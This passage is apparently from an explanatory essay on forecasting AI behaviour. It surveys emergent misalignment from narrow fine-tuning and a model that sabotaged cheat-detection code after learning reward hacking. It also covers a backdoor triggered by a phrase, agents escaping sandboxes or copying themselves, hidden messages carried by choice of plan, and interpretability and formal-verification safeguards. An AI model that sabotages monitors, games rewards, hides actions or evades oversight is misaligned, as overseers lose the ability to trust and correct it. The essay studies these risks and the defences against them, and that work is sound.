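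The researchers usually collected at least 30 answers to each question from the same model, using models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o4-mini. The tasks included science questions, coding problems and questions about a model's own attitudes, such as whether it would want to survive. On questions where models reasoned for longer or took more actions, a larger share of the error came from variance. Harder questions take longer, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts had similar accuracy, but a larger share of their error came from variance.

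The effect of model size was less clear. In the Qwen3 family of models, larger models' errors were more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance, so they may have learned the right target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

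Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks will look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. In *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, a critic writing as RobertM objects that in most of the experiments, consistency stayed the same or increased as models grew. RobertM adds that bias in a small network that can't do the task is different from bias in a capable model that has a different goal.

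The measure can also be misleading because it is a ratio of variance to total error. A third agent that deletes one wanted file in one run out of 100 would have an error of 0.01, of which 0.0001 is squared bias, so 99 per cent of its error would be variance. It would count as more incoherent than either of the other two agents, although it is far safer. An agent that carried out a harmful plan skilfully, with small random slips, could also get a high incoherence score if the researchers measured only the slips.

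The extra variety in answers after long reasoning may come from the questions and reveal little about the models. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that a long argument can make more of the answers to a question look plausible than a short one can. One member of the research team accepted part of the criticism, agreeing that "coherence" was a confusing word for consistency between repeated answers and that some of the writing had overstated what the results mean for alignment.

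The link between longer work and more varied errors is still useful to a forecaster, whatever causes it, because it suggests that one trial run will predict behaviour less well on a long task than on a short one. Averaging several attempts reduces the variance in proportion to their number. This works for exam questions, but usually not for an agent's actions, such as deleting a file.

### Insecure code and a change of character

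Developers often fine-tune a finished model, which means training it a little further on examples of a particular task. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for coding help and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. The examples contained nothing about ethics, politics or AI.

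The researchers then asked the model questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time. It said that AI should enslave humans, praised Nazis and gave dangerous advice to users who were bored. The original GPT-4o never gave misaligned answers to the same questions. On a larger set of preregistered questions, the rate was about 6 per cent, which is probably a fairer estimate of how far the change had spread.

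Three comparisons helped to narrow down the cause:

- A model fine-tuned on secure code gave no misaligned answers to the eight questions, so fine-tuning on code was not enough.
- Another learned from the same insecure code, but in its examples the user asked for flawed code for a legitimate reason, such as a class on computer security. It gave almost no misaligned answers.
- A third learned to comply with harmful requests. It complied much more often than the insecure-code model but seldom volunteered hostile views, so the effect was not simply a loss of the habit of refusing.

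The team also trained a version that wrote insecure code only when a certain phrase appeared in the request. It gave misaligned answers when the phrase was present and almost none otherwise. Anyone who tested it without knowing the phrase would probably have missed the misalignment.

Betley and colleagues found the effect by accident. Before publishing, they gave other researchers who knew the field well a long list of possible experiments and results, with the real ones mixed in, and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers found the real results highly surprising, especially the praise of Nazis and the hostility to humans. The survey didn't ask for probabilities, so it can't show how far off a numerical forecast would have been.

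The most common explanation is that the examples fit two lessons, to write insecure code and to be the sort of assistant that harms its users. As in the hospital example of Bellot and colleagues, both lessons fit all the training data and lead to different behaviour only in new situations. The broader lesson may be easier to learn for a model trained on a lot of text about malicious characters. The explanation also accounts for the second comparison, because an assistant that supplies flawed code to a security class isn't harming anyone.

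This explanation came after the result, so its support has to come from new cases. If it is right, other kinds of narrow harmful training should have the same effect, and an innocent reason for the bad behaviour should prevent that effect.

Later experiments support both implications. Edward Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous suggestions about extreme sports. The models became broadly misaligned, giving misaligned answers up to 40 per cent of the time. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) tested the second implication at Anthropic, in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a model documents about ways to cheat on programming tasks and then trained it on tasks where cheating worked. After learning to cheat, it also behaved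 badly in other situations, and in 12 per cent of trials it sabotaged code meant to detect cheating. When a line in the training instructions told the model that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated, but the wider misalignment fell by 75 to 90 per cent.

Either experiment could have refuted this explanation, so it does more than fit old results. It makes a pattern prediction, which gives the direction of the change but not its rate, and the rates vary widely. When trained on the same insecure code, GPT-4o-mini hardly changed, while some newer models have given misaligned answers up to half the time. The explanation also doesn't specify how harmful or varied the training examples must be before a model learns the broader lesson. A developer who wants to know what a new set of examples will do to a new model still has to train it and check the results, or find a warning sign inside the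 model. Researchers at Anthropic have tried to find such signs with *persona vectors*, internal directions that correspond to traits such as malice.

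## Does looking inside a model make its behaviour predictable?

Persona vectors are one of several attempts to predict a model's behaviour from what happens inside it instead of from its past outputs. Hayek thought that some systems could be predicted only by looking inside them. In *The Theory of Complex Phenomena*, he imagined that people found large numbers of computers in nature and wanted to predict what they would do. He argued that people would never succeed without a theory of the computers' structure, and that no amount of statistics relating inputs to outputs would bring them any closer.

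Machine learning counts against part of this. Language models have learned to predict the answers of a simple computer, the pocket calculator, from examples of sums, although nobody programmed the rules of arithmetic into them. Without using a model's weights, the forecasting program built by Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues predicts fairly well which questions the model will get right. People can also make predictions from a model's weights without a theory of what the weights do. *Nowcasting Future Performance for Population Pruning in Survival-of-the-Fittest Training* (2026) cites a study by Unterthiner and colleagues, who predicted the accuracy of trained networks from simple statistics of the weights in each layer, without running the networks on any data.

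Hayek's argument still has some force. Statistics from one set of conditions can fit several mechanisms that behave differently under other conditions, as in the hospital example of Bellot and colleagues. More data of the same kind won't show which mechanism is at work. A network that has learned to add may also have acquired the kind of theory Hayek had in mind. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) mentions studies that found structures inside networks that seem to carry out mathematical operations. In such cases prediction required the theory, but training extracted it from the statistics and left it in a form that people can't easily read.

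Some computers fit Hayek's description better than a calculator does. Wu and Hilton discuss SHA-256, a standard program that scrambles any input into a string of 256 bits. A record of past inputs and outputs is useless for predicting its output on a new input. But someone who knows that it scrambles thoroughly can estimate that any particular output has a probability of about 1 in 2^256. Hayek was therefore right about specific predictions for this program, but making a statistical one requires knowing only one general fact about the program's structure.

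Knowing a system's mechanism isn't always enough to predict its behaviour. Highfield (2026), in *How Science Works*, describes a check of CovidSim, a simulation that influenced British policy early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Its rules describe how a virus passes between people, and each of its 940 inputs has a meaning, but nobody knew all their exact values. When researchers ran it thousands of times with different plausible values, the average death toll in one scenario was almost double that of the single run in a well-known report. Three inputs caused half to two-thirds of the variation. A language model's developer has the opposite problem of knowing the weights but not what they mean.

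*Interpretability* researchers try to supply that meaning, mostly by studying *activations*, the numbers a model computes as it turns an input into an output. They have made several kinds of prediction this way, which differ a lot in strength and in the size of the models they cover.

### Proofs about a small network

A proof is the strongest kind of prediction. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 tiny networks to output the largest number in a list of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the networks were right for 99.92 per cent of lists.

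The researchers then worked out how the networks do this. Like a language model, each network has an attention mechanism, which sets how much each item in the input contributes to the output. It gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as a number that is smaller by one, and the network copies the number with the most weight in total. In the list 50, 3, 17, 20, nearly all the weight is on the 50. In the list 50, 49, 49, 49, the margin is much smaller. If each 49 has a weight of 1, the 50 has a weight of about 3.4 and the three 49s have a combined weight of 3.

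Someone who knew none of this could still prove how accurate a network is by running it on all 64⁴ (about 17 million) lists. The explanation allows a shorter proof. Because the attention mechanism takes a weighted average, a network that gets certain simple lists right must also get more complicated lists right. There are far fewer of these simple lists to check, because they contain at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. Even shorter proofs use the finding that attention to a number depends almost entirely on its size, and put an upper limit on the error that everything else could cause.

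| Method of proof | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy it proves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Run the network on every list | 140 trillion | 99.9 per cent |
| Check only the simple lists | 34 million | at least 95.3 per cent |
| Use nearly the whole explanation | 2 million | at least 70.2 per cent |
| The same, with a cruder limit on one unexplained part | 2 million | at least 0.0003 per cent |

The networks are equally accurate in every row, but the proofs differ in how much of that accuracy they can establish. A shorter proof requires more understanding of the network and usually gives a looser bound. When Gross and colleagues compared proofs of similar length, the bounds tended to be tighter for networks that matched the explanation more closely.

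The bound in the last row is almost worthless because a proof must allow for the worst case in whatever the explanation leaves out. Suppose an explanation leaves out 10,000 small effects, each of which could change a score by 1 in either direction. If the effects are unrelated, they mostly cancel, and their total is typically around 100. But unless the proof rules out all of them pointing the same way, its bound must allow for a total of 10,000. May could rely on cancellation because he assumed that the links in his food webs were random, but nobody can simply assume that the effects cancel in a particular trained network. Gross and colleagues consider these accumulating errors the main obstacle to short proofs, and suspect that many networks have no short explanation of why the errors cancel.

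Since then researchers have applied the method to new tasks more than to bigger models. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) lists two follow-up studies. It recommends such proofs as a test for any mechanistic explanation, because a wrong or vague explanation leads to a poor bound. One follow-up covers small networks that combine the elements of mathematical groups, which is still a single, exactly defined task. For a coding agent, a proof would also need a formal definition of "a file the user still needs" and of the situations the agent will meet.

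### Estimating what is too rare to sample

Gross and colleagues suggest that researchers might get further by estimating what is typical instead of proving what happens in the worst case. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that funded their project, is developing such estimates. Unlike a proof, an estimate can be wrong, but it doesn't have to assume the worst about every unexplained effect.

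ARC is particularly interested in outputs that are too rare to turn up in tests. Wu and Hilton tested methods for estimating how often language models of one, two and four layers would rate a particular token as the most probable next one, given random inputs such as strings of English words. They ran each model about 4.3 billion times to find the true frequencies, which were between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion for the tokens they chose. Each estimation method could use only 65,536 runs, so ordinary sampling would nearly always have missed the token.

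Some of their methods search for inputs that produce the rare token. If a search makes a certain input 1,000 times as common as it would naturally be, each success with that input counts as only a thousandth of a success. Formally, if p(x) is the natural probability of input x and q(x) its probability in the search, then

P(rare output) = E_q[ (p(x)/q(x)) × 1(x gives the rare output) ],

where 1(…) is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. This works well only if the search finds some inputs that produce the output.

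Another of their methods needs no such input. It splits the activations just before the output into two parts and assumes that the parts vary independently. Suppose a model produces the rare token only when both parts are unusually large. In 1,000 runs, each part is unusually large three times, but never in the same run as the other. Combining every first part with every second part gives a million artificial cases, of which 3 × 3 = 9 would produce the token, so the estimate is 9 in a million. This estimate is too low if the two parts tend to be large together in reality, and too high if they never are.

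In these models, both approaches beat ordinary sampling, but searching for bad inputs gave better estimates than extrapolating from the model's internal activations. Wu and Hilton remain interested in extrapolation because it might work where a search fails, as with the hash function SHA-256, where nobody can find an input that produces a chosen output. They also acknowledge that a single token is an unrealistic target. A developer who feared one token could block it, and the behaviours people worry about, such as carrying out a harmful plan, take many steps.

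Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, tested a new method on the same small models. It breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. If a tenth of cases pass a first threshold, a tenth of those pass a second, and so on for six thresholds, the final event has a probability of one in a million, although no single step is rarer than one in ten. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, the new method was more accurate than Wu and Hilton's extrapolation for two of the three models and nearly as accurate for the third. When underestimates counted as much worse, the older method could score better, because its errors were mostly overestimates. A developer checking for catastrophic failures might well prefer the older method for that reason, despite its additional false alarms.

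ARC's more recent work estimates a network's average output without sampling, that is, without running the network on any actual inputs. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies multilayer perceptrons, a simple type of network without attention. The algorithm starts with a description of the possible inputs, such as their average and how much they vary, then calculates from the weights how each layer changes this description until it reaches the output.

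For networks with four layers of 256 units each, the best versions of the algorithm were about 10 to 100 times as efficient as sampling. They did especially well on rare events. Using about as much computation as 5,695 samples, the algorithm estimated probabilities around 1 in 570,000 to within 30 per cent. With the same computation, sampling would almost always give an estimate of zero, which is very close to the true probability in absolute terms but misses that the event can happen. *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained* compares the problem to a lock that opens on one combination. Someone who tries a few combinations will conclude that the lock never opens, which is nearly right on average but overlooks the combination that opens it.

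These networks had random weights, however, so they hadn't learned anything. The algorithm also did worse than sampling in some tests with eight layers. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) can now calculate averages for a network with disorganised weights, as one can for Weaver's billiard balls, but training organises the networks people use into particular structures that the simple descriptions leave out. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the result to the base case of a proof by induction. The inductive step would be to update the estimate each time training changes the weights, which ARC expects to be much harder.

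### Signs in a model's activations

Persona vectors are much less rigorous than these estimates but already work on language models that people use. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen, Arditi and colleagues found internal directions for traits such as malice, sycophancy (flattering users or agreeing with them too readily) and a tendency to make up facts. To find the direction for malice, they had a model answer the same questions under instructions that encouraged malice and under instructions that discouraged it. They then subtracted the average activations for the answers without the trait from those for the answers with it:

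v = average(h | malicious answers) − average(h | other answers),

where h is the list of activations at one layer of the model. The further a new set of activations lies in the direction v, the stronger the sign of malice.

A developer can read this signal before the model starts its answer, so it works as a short-range forecast. The signal detected large changes, such as those caused by openly different instructions, better than subtle ones.

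The researchers also used the vectors to forecast how fine-tuning would change a model's traits. For each training example, they compared the answer in the data with the model's own answer. If the data's answers lie further along the malice direction on average than the model's own, training on them should make the model more malicious. Researchers can make this forecast from the data and the existing model, without a training run.

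Chen and colleagues tested this on two open models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, using training data that ranged from openly malicious answers to flawed mathematics. The measure taken from the data predicted well how strongly each trait appeared after training. It also picked out troublesome examples in real chat records, including some that another language model had not flagged. They also measured how far training had moved a model's activations along each direction, and this shift correlated with the change in the trait, with coefficients between 0.76 and 0.97.

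This partly fills the gap that emergent misalignment exposed, since a developer could now get a warning from data that never mentions ethics. But it mainly ranks datasets by risk and doesn't predict how often a model will give misaligned answers. The developer also has to name a trait before looking for its direction, and nobody would have thought to look for a calculator-hacking direction before OpenAI noticed the behaviour. And because the researchers produced the traits by instructing the model to show them, the malice direction may partly represent playing a villain on request, which could differ from whatever leads an agent to delete a file and hide the deletion.

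### How data might shape a model

A more ambitious aim is to predict from the training data which mechanism a model will learn. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue that alignment depends on this, because nearly all current alignment methods work by changing the data, and how the data shapes the mechanism is still poorly understood.

Their main theoretical tool is singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed. It compares possible solutions by their loss and by a number called the *local learning coefficient*, λ, which measures their complexity. A solution is simple in this sense, with a low λ, if many slightly different settings of the weights work about equally well. For a learner that follows the rules of probability exactly, the support for solution u after n examples is approximately

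log Z(u) ≈ −n ℓ(u) − λ(u) log n,

where ℓ(u) is the loss. If u is a simple solution and v a more complex one that fits better, the logarithm of the odds in favour of u is

[λ(v) − λ(u)] log n − n [ℓ(u) − ℓ(v)].

The first term is the advantage of simplicity, which grows slowly with n, and the second is the penalty for the worse fit, which grows in proportion to n. In an invented example, the complexities differ by 10 and the losses by 0.001. With 1,000 examples, the terms are 69 and 1, so the learner strongly favours the simple solution. With a million, they are 138 and 1,000, so it strongly favours the accurate one. The switch happens at about 117,000 examples.

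Suppose u is "delete any folder with 'old' in its name" and v is "delete a folder after checking that nobody needs it". If a few training examples contain a valuable folder with "old" in its name, u fits slightly worse, but the learner may still prefer it for a long time. If no example contains such a folder, the second term is zero and more data only strengthens the preference for u. Knowing which rule the learner prefers would be a reason to expect one of two mechanisms that have behaved identically so far. Bellot and colleagues' observer lacked this kind of information.

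The theory supports a pattern prediction, that training will favour simple solutions until there is enough evidence against them. It is harder to apply to a real model, because most of its results are about idealised learners, and the usual training algorithms don't necessarily find the solutions such a learner would prefer. Researchers can estimate λ for a model they have trained, but to forecast which of two solutions training will produce, they would have to know both in advance. "Simple" also doesn't have its everyday meaning here, so nobody can tell from an English description which of the two folder rules has the lower λ.

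Some experiments support the general idea. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite studies in which small language models first learned which words tend to follow each other, then longer phrases, and then more complicated structures such as nested brackets. The order in which a model learns things may therefore be easier to predict than exactly what it ends up learning.

### A formula for when answers turn bad

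In October 2026 two physicists at George Washington University, Neil Johnson and Frank Yingjie Huo, attracted attention with a formula for when a chatbot's output switches from acceptable to harmful. Their tests were considerably narrower than the claim in Live Science's headline, *Simple math can predict when AI is about to go rogue*.

Johnson and Huo (2025), in *Jekyll-and-Hyde Tipping Point in an AI's Behavior*, had derived an exact formula for a single attention mechanism. *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI* (2026) extends it to models with many layers. The formula represents the prompt, the acceptable content and the harmful content as lists of numbers P, B and D, and measures how similar two of them are by multiplying matching entries and adding the results (written with a dot). The output tips from B to D when

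L = [B·(D − B)] / [(P − B)·(B − D)].

L summarises how attention develops across the layers as the text grows. In the simplest case, we can think of it as the share of attention still on the prompt, with the rest on the acceptable text written so far. Suppose the prompt is more similar to acceptable content (P·B = 1) than to harmful content (P·D = 0.4), but the acceptable text is slightly more similar to harmful content (B·D = 1.2) than to acceptable content (B·B = 1). The right-hand side is 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. If every sentence gets equal attention and the prompt is one sentence long, the prompt's share falls to a quarter after three sentences of reply. From then on, the model produces harmful content.

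This claim is mechanistic, since it follows from how attention works, and it could turn out to be wrong. It also suggests a remedy, since earlier conversation that is unlike the harmful content should delay the switch. The researchers tested the formula on 18 combinations of model and prompt. They excluded two very close to the predicted boundary, and the formula was correct for 15 of the remaining 16. Someone guessing between two equally likely results would do that well about 3 times in 10,000. A later paper, *Many-body Tipping Dynamics of ChatGPT-like AIs* (2026), reports good agreement for models with 124 million to 12 billion parameters, without adjusting the formula to each model.

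Sixteen cases are few, though, and random guessing is an easy method to beat. To get a usable formula, the researchers treated all the attention mechanisms in a layer as one and represented each sentence as a single point. They also had to specify beforehand which content was acceptable and which was harmful. For an agent that reads files and runs commands, making that distinction would take most of the effort, because "delete this folder" can be acceptable or harmful depending on what the folder contains.

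### What an explanation can miss

A sceptic might object that all these explanations are partial. Researchers understood nearly everything important about the networks that find the largest of four numbers, but even there the shortest useful proofs lost almost a third of the accuracy. In a large model, an explanation could account for 99.9 per cent of a coding agent's actions and still leave out the mechanism behind its rare deletions. Good average agreement between an explanation and a model is therefore weak evidence about the cases that matter most for safety.

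Internal signals can also change their meaning under distribution shift. Researchers label a signal by looking at the examples they have, just as an observer infers an agent's goal from past choices. Suppose the coding agent's "leftover" signal has been strong only for old files that nobody needed. It could represent either being unneeded or having an old date, and those differ for a folder of old family photographs that people still want. Labels can also mislead people about a signal's effects, as happened with the peacefulness directions in Claude Mythos Preview.

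Failing to find a dangerous mechanism is not the same as showing that there isn't one. Imagine a 10 per cent chance that a model has a hidden tendency to sabotage its users' work, and an inspection that finds such a tendency 60 per cent of the time when it exists and never raises a false alarm. After a clean inspection, the probability is

(0.1 × 0.4) / (0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9) ≈ 4 per cent.

The inspection has more than halved the risk. But a figure like 60 per cent usually comes from models in which researchers deliberately planted a flaw, and a flaw that arises by itself may be harder to find.

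Many interpretability researchers accept much of this. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, argued in a 2025 essay, *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, that the field should aim to provide one layer of protection among several. If an activation monitor misses 40 per cent of bad actions, a review of the logs misses 50 per cent, and their errors are unrelated, together they miss only 20 per cent. The activation monitor is valuable because it relies on different evidence from the log review. For example, if a model behaves well because it has recognised a test, its activations may still show signs that it recognised the test.

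Compact proofs are another way to address the worry that an explanation has missed something. Anything the explanation leaves out makes the bound looser, so gaps don't go unnoticed. This works well where such proofs exist, but at present they exist only for very small networks.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) replies that an explanation can be complete because people don't have to understand it. *Competing with sampling* allows that an explanation might be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible. An algorithm would use it to estimate how often the network does something. Hayek's natural computers would then be predictable through a theory that nobody understands. ARC also hopes to train models to lower the estimated rate of catastrophe, as *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes. The estimate would have to be very robust, because training might otherwise lower it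 without lowering the actual rate.

The plan depends on two assumptions, which Christiano (2026) states in *Returning to ARC*. One is that every regularity in a computation has an explanation. Christiano points out that when mathematicians and physicists find a surprising regularity, such as billiard balls gathering on one side of the table, they nearly always explain it eventually. Anyone can measure how often GPT-5.6 solves a certain kind of mathematics problem, but nobody can derive that rate from how the model works. Christiano thinks large models differ from billiard balls only in complexity.

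The other assumption is that finding the explanation isn't much harder than training the network. Christiano thinks the chance of this is less than even. He gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI systems overtake its researchers. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks there is a good chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

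## What can be guaranteed by how a system is built?

Engineers can limit what a model is able to do without being able to explain what happens inside it. For example, file permissions can protect a client's photographs from a coding agent, whatever commands the agent issues. Structural claims like this don't require a theory of the model's weights or a record of its past behaviour, but they rely on assumptions about everything around the model, and those assumptions can be hard to establish.

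### A limit on spending

Suppose a company lets AI agents buy supplies. The agents can't pay anyone directly. They send every payment request to a payment gate, a short program that keeps a daily total for each agent and blocks any payment that would take the total above €100. If the company runs N agents for D days, its loss L can't exceed a simple limit:

L ≤ €100 × N × D.

For 20 agents and 30 days, the limit is €60,000. Nobody has to predict what the agents will do to know this. The limit stays the same if the agents are careless, behave well only in tests, or are taken over by an attacker, or if the developer replaces the model overnight. It is therefore unaffected by distribution shift and evaluation awareness, which can invalidate a statistical claim.

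However, the limit may be far above the real loss. If the agents usually waste €40 a month between them, past payments give a much better estimate of next month's loss than the €60,000 limit does. The limit also covers only money, and an agent could do serious harm while spending little or nothing, for example by ordering a dangerous chemical for €50 or sending customers false information.

The calculation relies on three assumptions, and it fails if any one of them is false.

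The gate has to work as described. Suppose it checks an agent's total, approves the payment and only then updates the total. An agent that sends 50 requests for €100 each at the same moment may get them all approved, and so spend €5,000 in a day, because the total is still zero at every check.

The gate also has to be the only way to spend money. Suppose the agents can start servers on the company's cloud account, which is billed at the end of the month. Then the loss has no limit even if the gate works perfectly, and checking the gate's code would not reveal the problem. In 2026 AI agents got out of test environments that their developers had meant to keep sealed, so even specialists can be wrong about whether a system has another way out.

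Finally, the number of agents has to stay fixed. Suppose each agent can start copies of itself, and each copy gets its own allowance of €100. If every agent makes one copy a day, a single agent becomes two on the second day and four on the third. The limit after D days is then

€100 × (1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(D−1)) = €100 × (2^D − 1).

After 30 days this comes to about €107 billion, compared with €3,000 for one agent that can't copy itself. The company can fix this by setting one daily cap for all its agents together, however many there are.

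### A world model, a specification and a verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending this kind of reasoning to AI systems with much more complicated effects. It argues that tests alone can't justify enough confidence, because testers may miss a serious failure. OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, for example, but users got around its safety precautions within a day of its release. The paper compares AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4 per cent per decade.

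A guaranteed safe system, in their sense, has three parts besides the AI itself:

- A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world.
- A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier* proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

The payment gate has simple versions of all three.

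| Part | In the payment example | What could be wrong with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| World model | Money leaves the company only through the gate, and there are always 20 agents. | The agents can also order cloud servers. |
| Specification | The agents spend at most €60,000 in 30 days. | The company also cares about what they buy. |
| Verifier | A program checks a proof that the gate's code enforces the daily limit. | The checking program has a bug. |

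A verifier would have caught the bug with simultaneous requests, because no valid proof exists for that code. It would have missed the cloud servers, because the world model doesn't include them.

Checking a proof about code is called *formal verification*. Rice's theorem rules out a method that works for every program, but engineers don't need one. Omohundro, who has proposed a similar approach with the physicist Max Tegmark, points out that engineers can design their systems to be easy to verify.

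Unlike compact proofs, this approach doesn't need an explanation of the network, because the verifier can check each of the AI's outputs before anyone acts on it. Dalrymple and colleagues expect that a world model will often be simpler than the AI that acts in it, just as the rules of chess are simpler than a program that plays chess well.

An AI whose outputs are checked might still pass on a hidden message through its choice between acceptable outputs. If 1,024 plans all meet the specification, the choice of plan can carry 10 bits of information, since 2^10 = 1,024. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the approach by one of its co-authors, suggests also proving that only one solution is acceptable. The AI can then only give that solution or withhold it, and that choice carries a single bit.

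A proof about the world model is only as reliable as the model. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for this. If the world model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step, a property that the verifier has proved for n steps will hold in the real world with probability at least

(1 − ε)^n.

If ε is 0.001 per day, this is 97 per cent for 30 days but only 69 per cent for a year. Only a better world model, not a more careful proof, would raise either figure.

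### What the proof leaves out

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) argues that this dependence on the model prevents formal verification from guaranteeing safety against most of the dangers people worry about. Dickson's example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used formal verification to show that the landing software would not fail because of its own bugs. Their proof did not cover the landing itself, or what would happen if a transistor failed. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes about a fifth of the risk to software. Perfect software would therefore have reduced the failure rate only from about 50 to 40 per cent.

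Living things are much harder to model than spacecraft. Dickson argues that proving a DNA sequence harmless would require simulating a virus in a human body over several years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Simulating a whole body would also require a detailed description of its starting state, and Google's researchers needed years to map just a millionth of a human brain.

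Ammann replies that a world model can be true without being exact. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can't give the temperature at noon, but it is enough to prove that a part which melts at 60 degrees won't melt. Such a model is a *sound overapproximation*, meaning that it allows for everything that can happen and possibly for things that can't. The payment example uses an extreme one, in which the agents may request any payment at any time.

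Ammann suggests checking whether any protein that a virus makes could help it enter a human cell. If none could, the virus can't infect anyone, so there is no need to simulate a body. The check would also reject some useful gene therapies, which have to enter cells too. Doing this check is a much smaller task than the one Dickson describes, but it may still be too hard. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds says that proofs about biology would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

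A critic of Ammann's essay calls it "risible" to claim that anyone can build overapproximations that are both sound and useful. The critic also finds it odd that supporters want to monitor a system after its release, since a real guarantee would make this pointless. On the second point, the critic overlooks the monitor's purpose. In Dalrymple and colleagues' example of a self-driving car, the monitor checks whether the world model's assumptions still hold, and a simpler backup system takes over if they don't.

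A backup can also make the proof easier. In one design that Ammann describes, a capable but untrusted controller runs the system, and the verifier only has to show that the backup could still return the system to safety after the next couple of steps. Dickson expects guarantees to cover only short periods, which is enough for this design. But the design works only if there is a safe state to return to, as when a backup cools an overheating machine. A backup can't recover a payment or restore a deleted file that has no other copy.

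### Harm is hard to define

Even a perfect world model is useless without a specification, and Dickson doubts that anyone can write one for the most worrying harms. For example, a rule against false statements would not prevent misinformation, because a chatbot could mislead people by presenting a genuine photograph out of context. A commenter on Dickson's essay gives the example of a program that sends ordinary requests to an online database and triggers an unknown bug. Proving that this will never happen would require describing every other program that the first might affect.

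Supporters of the approach mostly respond by choosing narrower claims. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest DNA synthesis machines that provably can't make certain pathogens, and computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials. Neither example requires a general definition of harm. Dickson also criticises supporters for promising a failure rate of zero, but Martinez Suñe points out that a specification can allow some probability of harm.

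Ammann accepts that the approach isn't suitable for chatbots, or for problems that depend on what individual people do, and recommends it for systems such as power grids and supply chains. This is a large concession, because many of the dangers of advanced AI involve people. Another critic asks how anyone could build a sound overapproximation of human psychology, meaning a model that includes every reaction people could have. The most cautious model would allow any reaction to any message. Under that model no message is provably safe, so only a system that sends no messages would meet the specification.

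Dickson raises a practical problem with trusting someone else's proof, which is how a buyer would know that a machine is the one the proof describes, with no hidden defects or deliberate changes. Ammann proposes tamper-resistant hardware and cryptography that ties the proof to a particular system. These add assumptions, though engineers can test them separately.

### Proofs became cheaper in 2026

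In 2026 AI systems began to produce proofs of major theorems that computers can check. Omohundro had reported in the discussion of Dickson's essay that several experts expected AI to match people with doctorates at proving theorems by then. Their forecast was right, though it may have been too cautious.

Checking a proof is much easier than finding one, so the verifier can be simple. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, a few hundred lines of code are enough to check a formal proof. A company can therefore ask an AI it doesn't trust to write both the payment gate and a proof that the gate works. If the proof is wrong, the verifier will reject it.

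Until recently, such proofs took so much expert labour that few programs had them. One exception was seL4, the small core of an operating system. An American military research programme used verified components like it in a helicopter, and they withstood sustained attacks by testers. The labour grew quickly with the size of the program, but AI can now do much of it.

The world model and the specification haven't become easier to produce to the same extent as the proof. When an AI proves a famous conjecture, mathematicians have usually agreed on the statement long before, and no fact about the physical world can make the proof wrong. The company with the payment gate has to choose its own statement. If it chooses "No agent spends more than €100 in a calendar day", an agent can spend €100 at 23:59 and another €100 two minutes later, even if an AI has proved that the code meets the specification.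 The proof also wouldn't show that the agents have access to a cloud account, through which they could spend money without using the gate.

In 2024, Dickson accepted that AI would probably help with proving, but argued that modelling and specification were the greater difficulties. The results of 2026 are consistent with that. They also don't rule out Ammann's reply that AI can help with modelling and specification, by drafting models and searching for awkward cases such as the two payments around midnight. A person still has to decide whether such a case matters. Ammann also wants people to be able to read the finished model, because an AI that makes mistakes, or schemes, could build errors into it.

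In *Safeguarded AI*, a May 2026 plan for a British government research programme, Ammann writes that as proving scales up, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". The programme had intended to spend £18 million on training specialised AI models, but general models improved so quickly that it moved the money to tools for modelling and verification. It also gave less weight to its earlier aim of building agreement that developers should release powerful AI only behind verified gatekeepers, because timely international agreement had become less likely. Its first applications are in cybersecurity, where much of the world model consists of other software.

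Hatfield-Dodds also supports using AI to write verified software, but doesn't consider it a substitute for work on making AI itself safe.

### A predictor without goals

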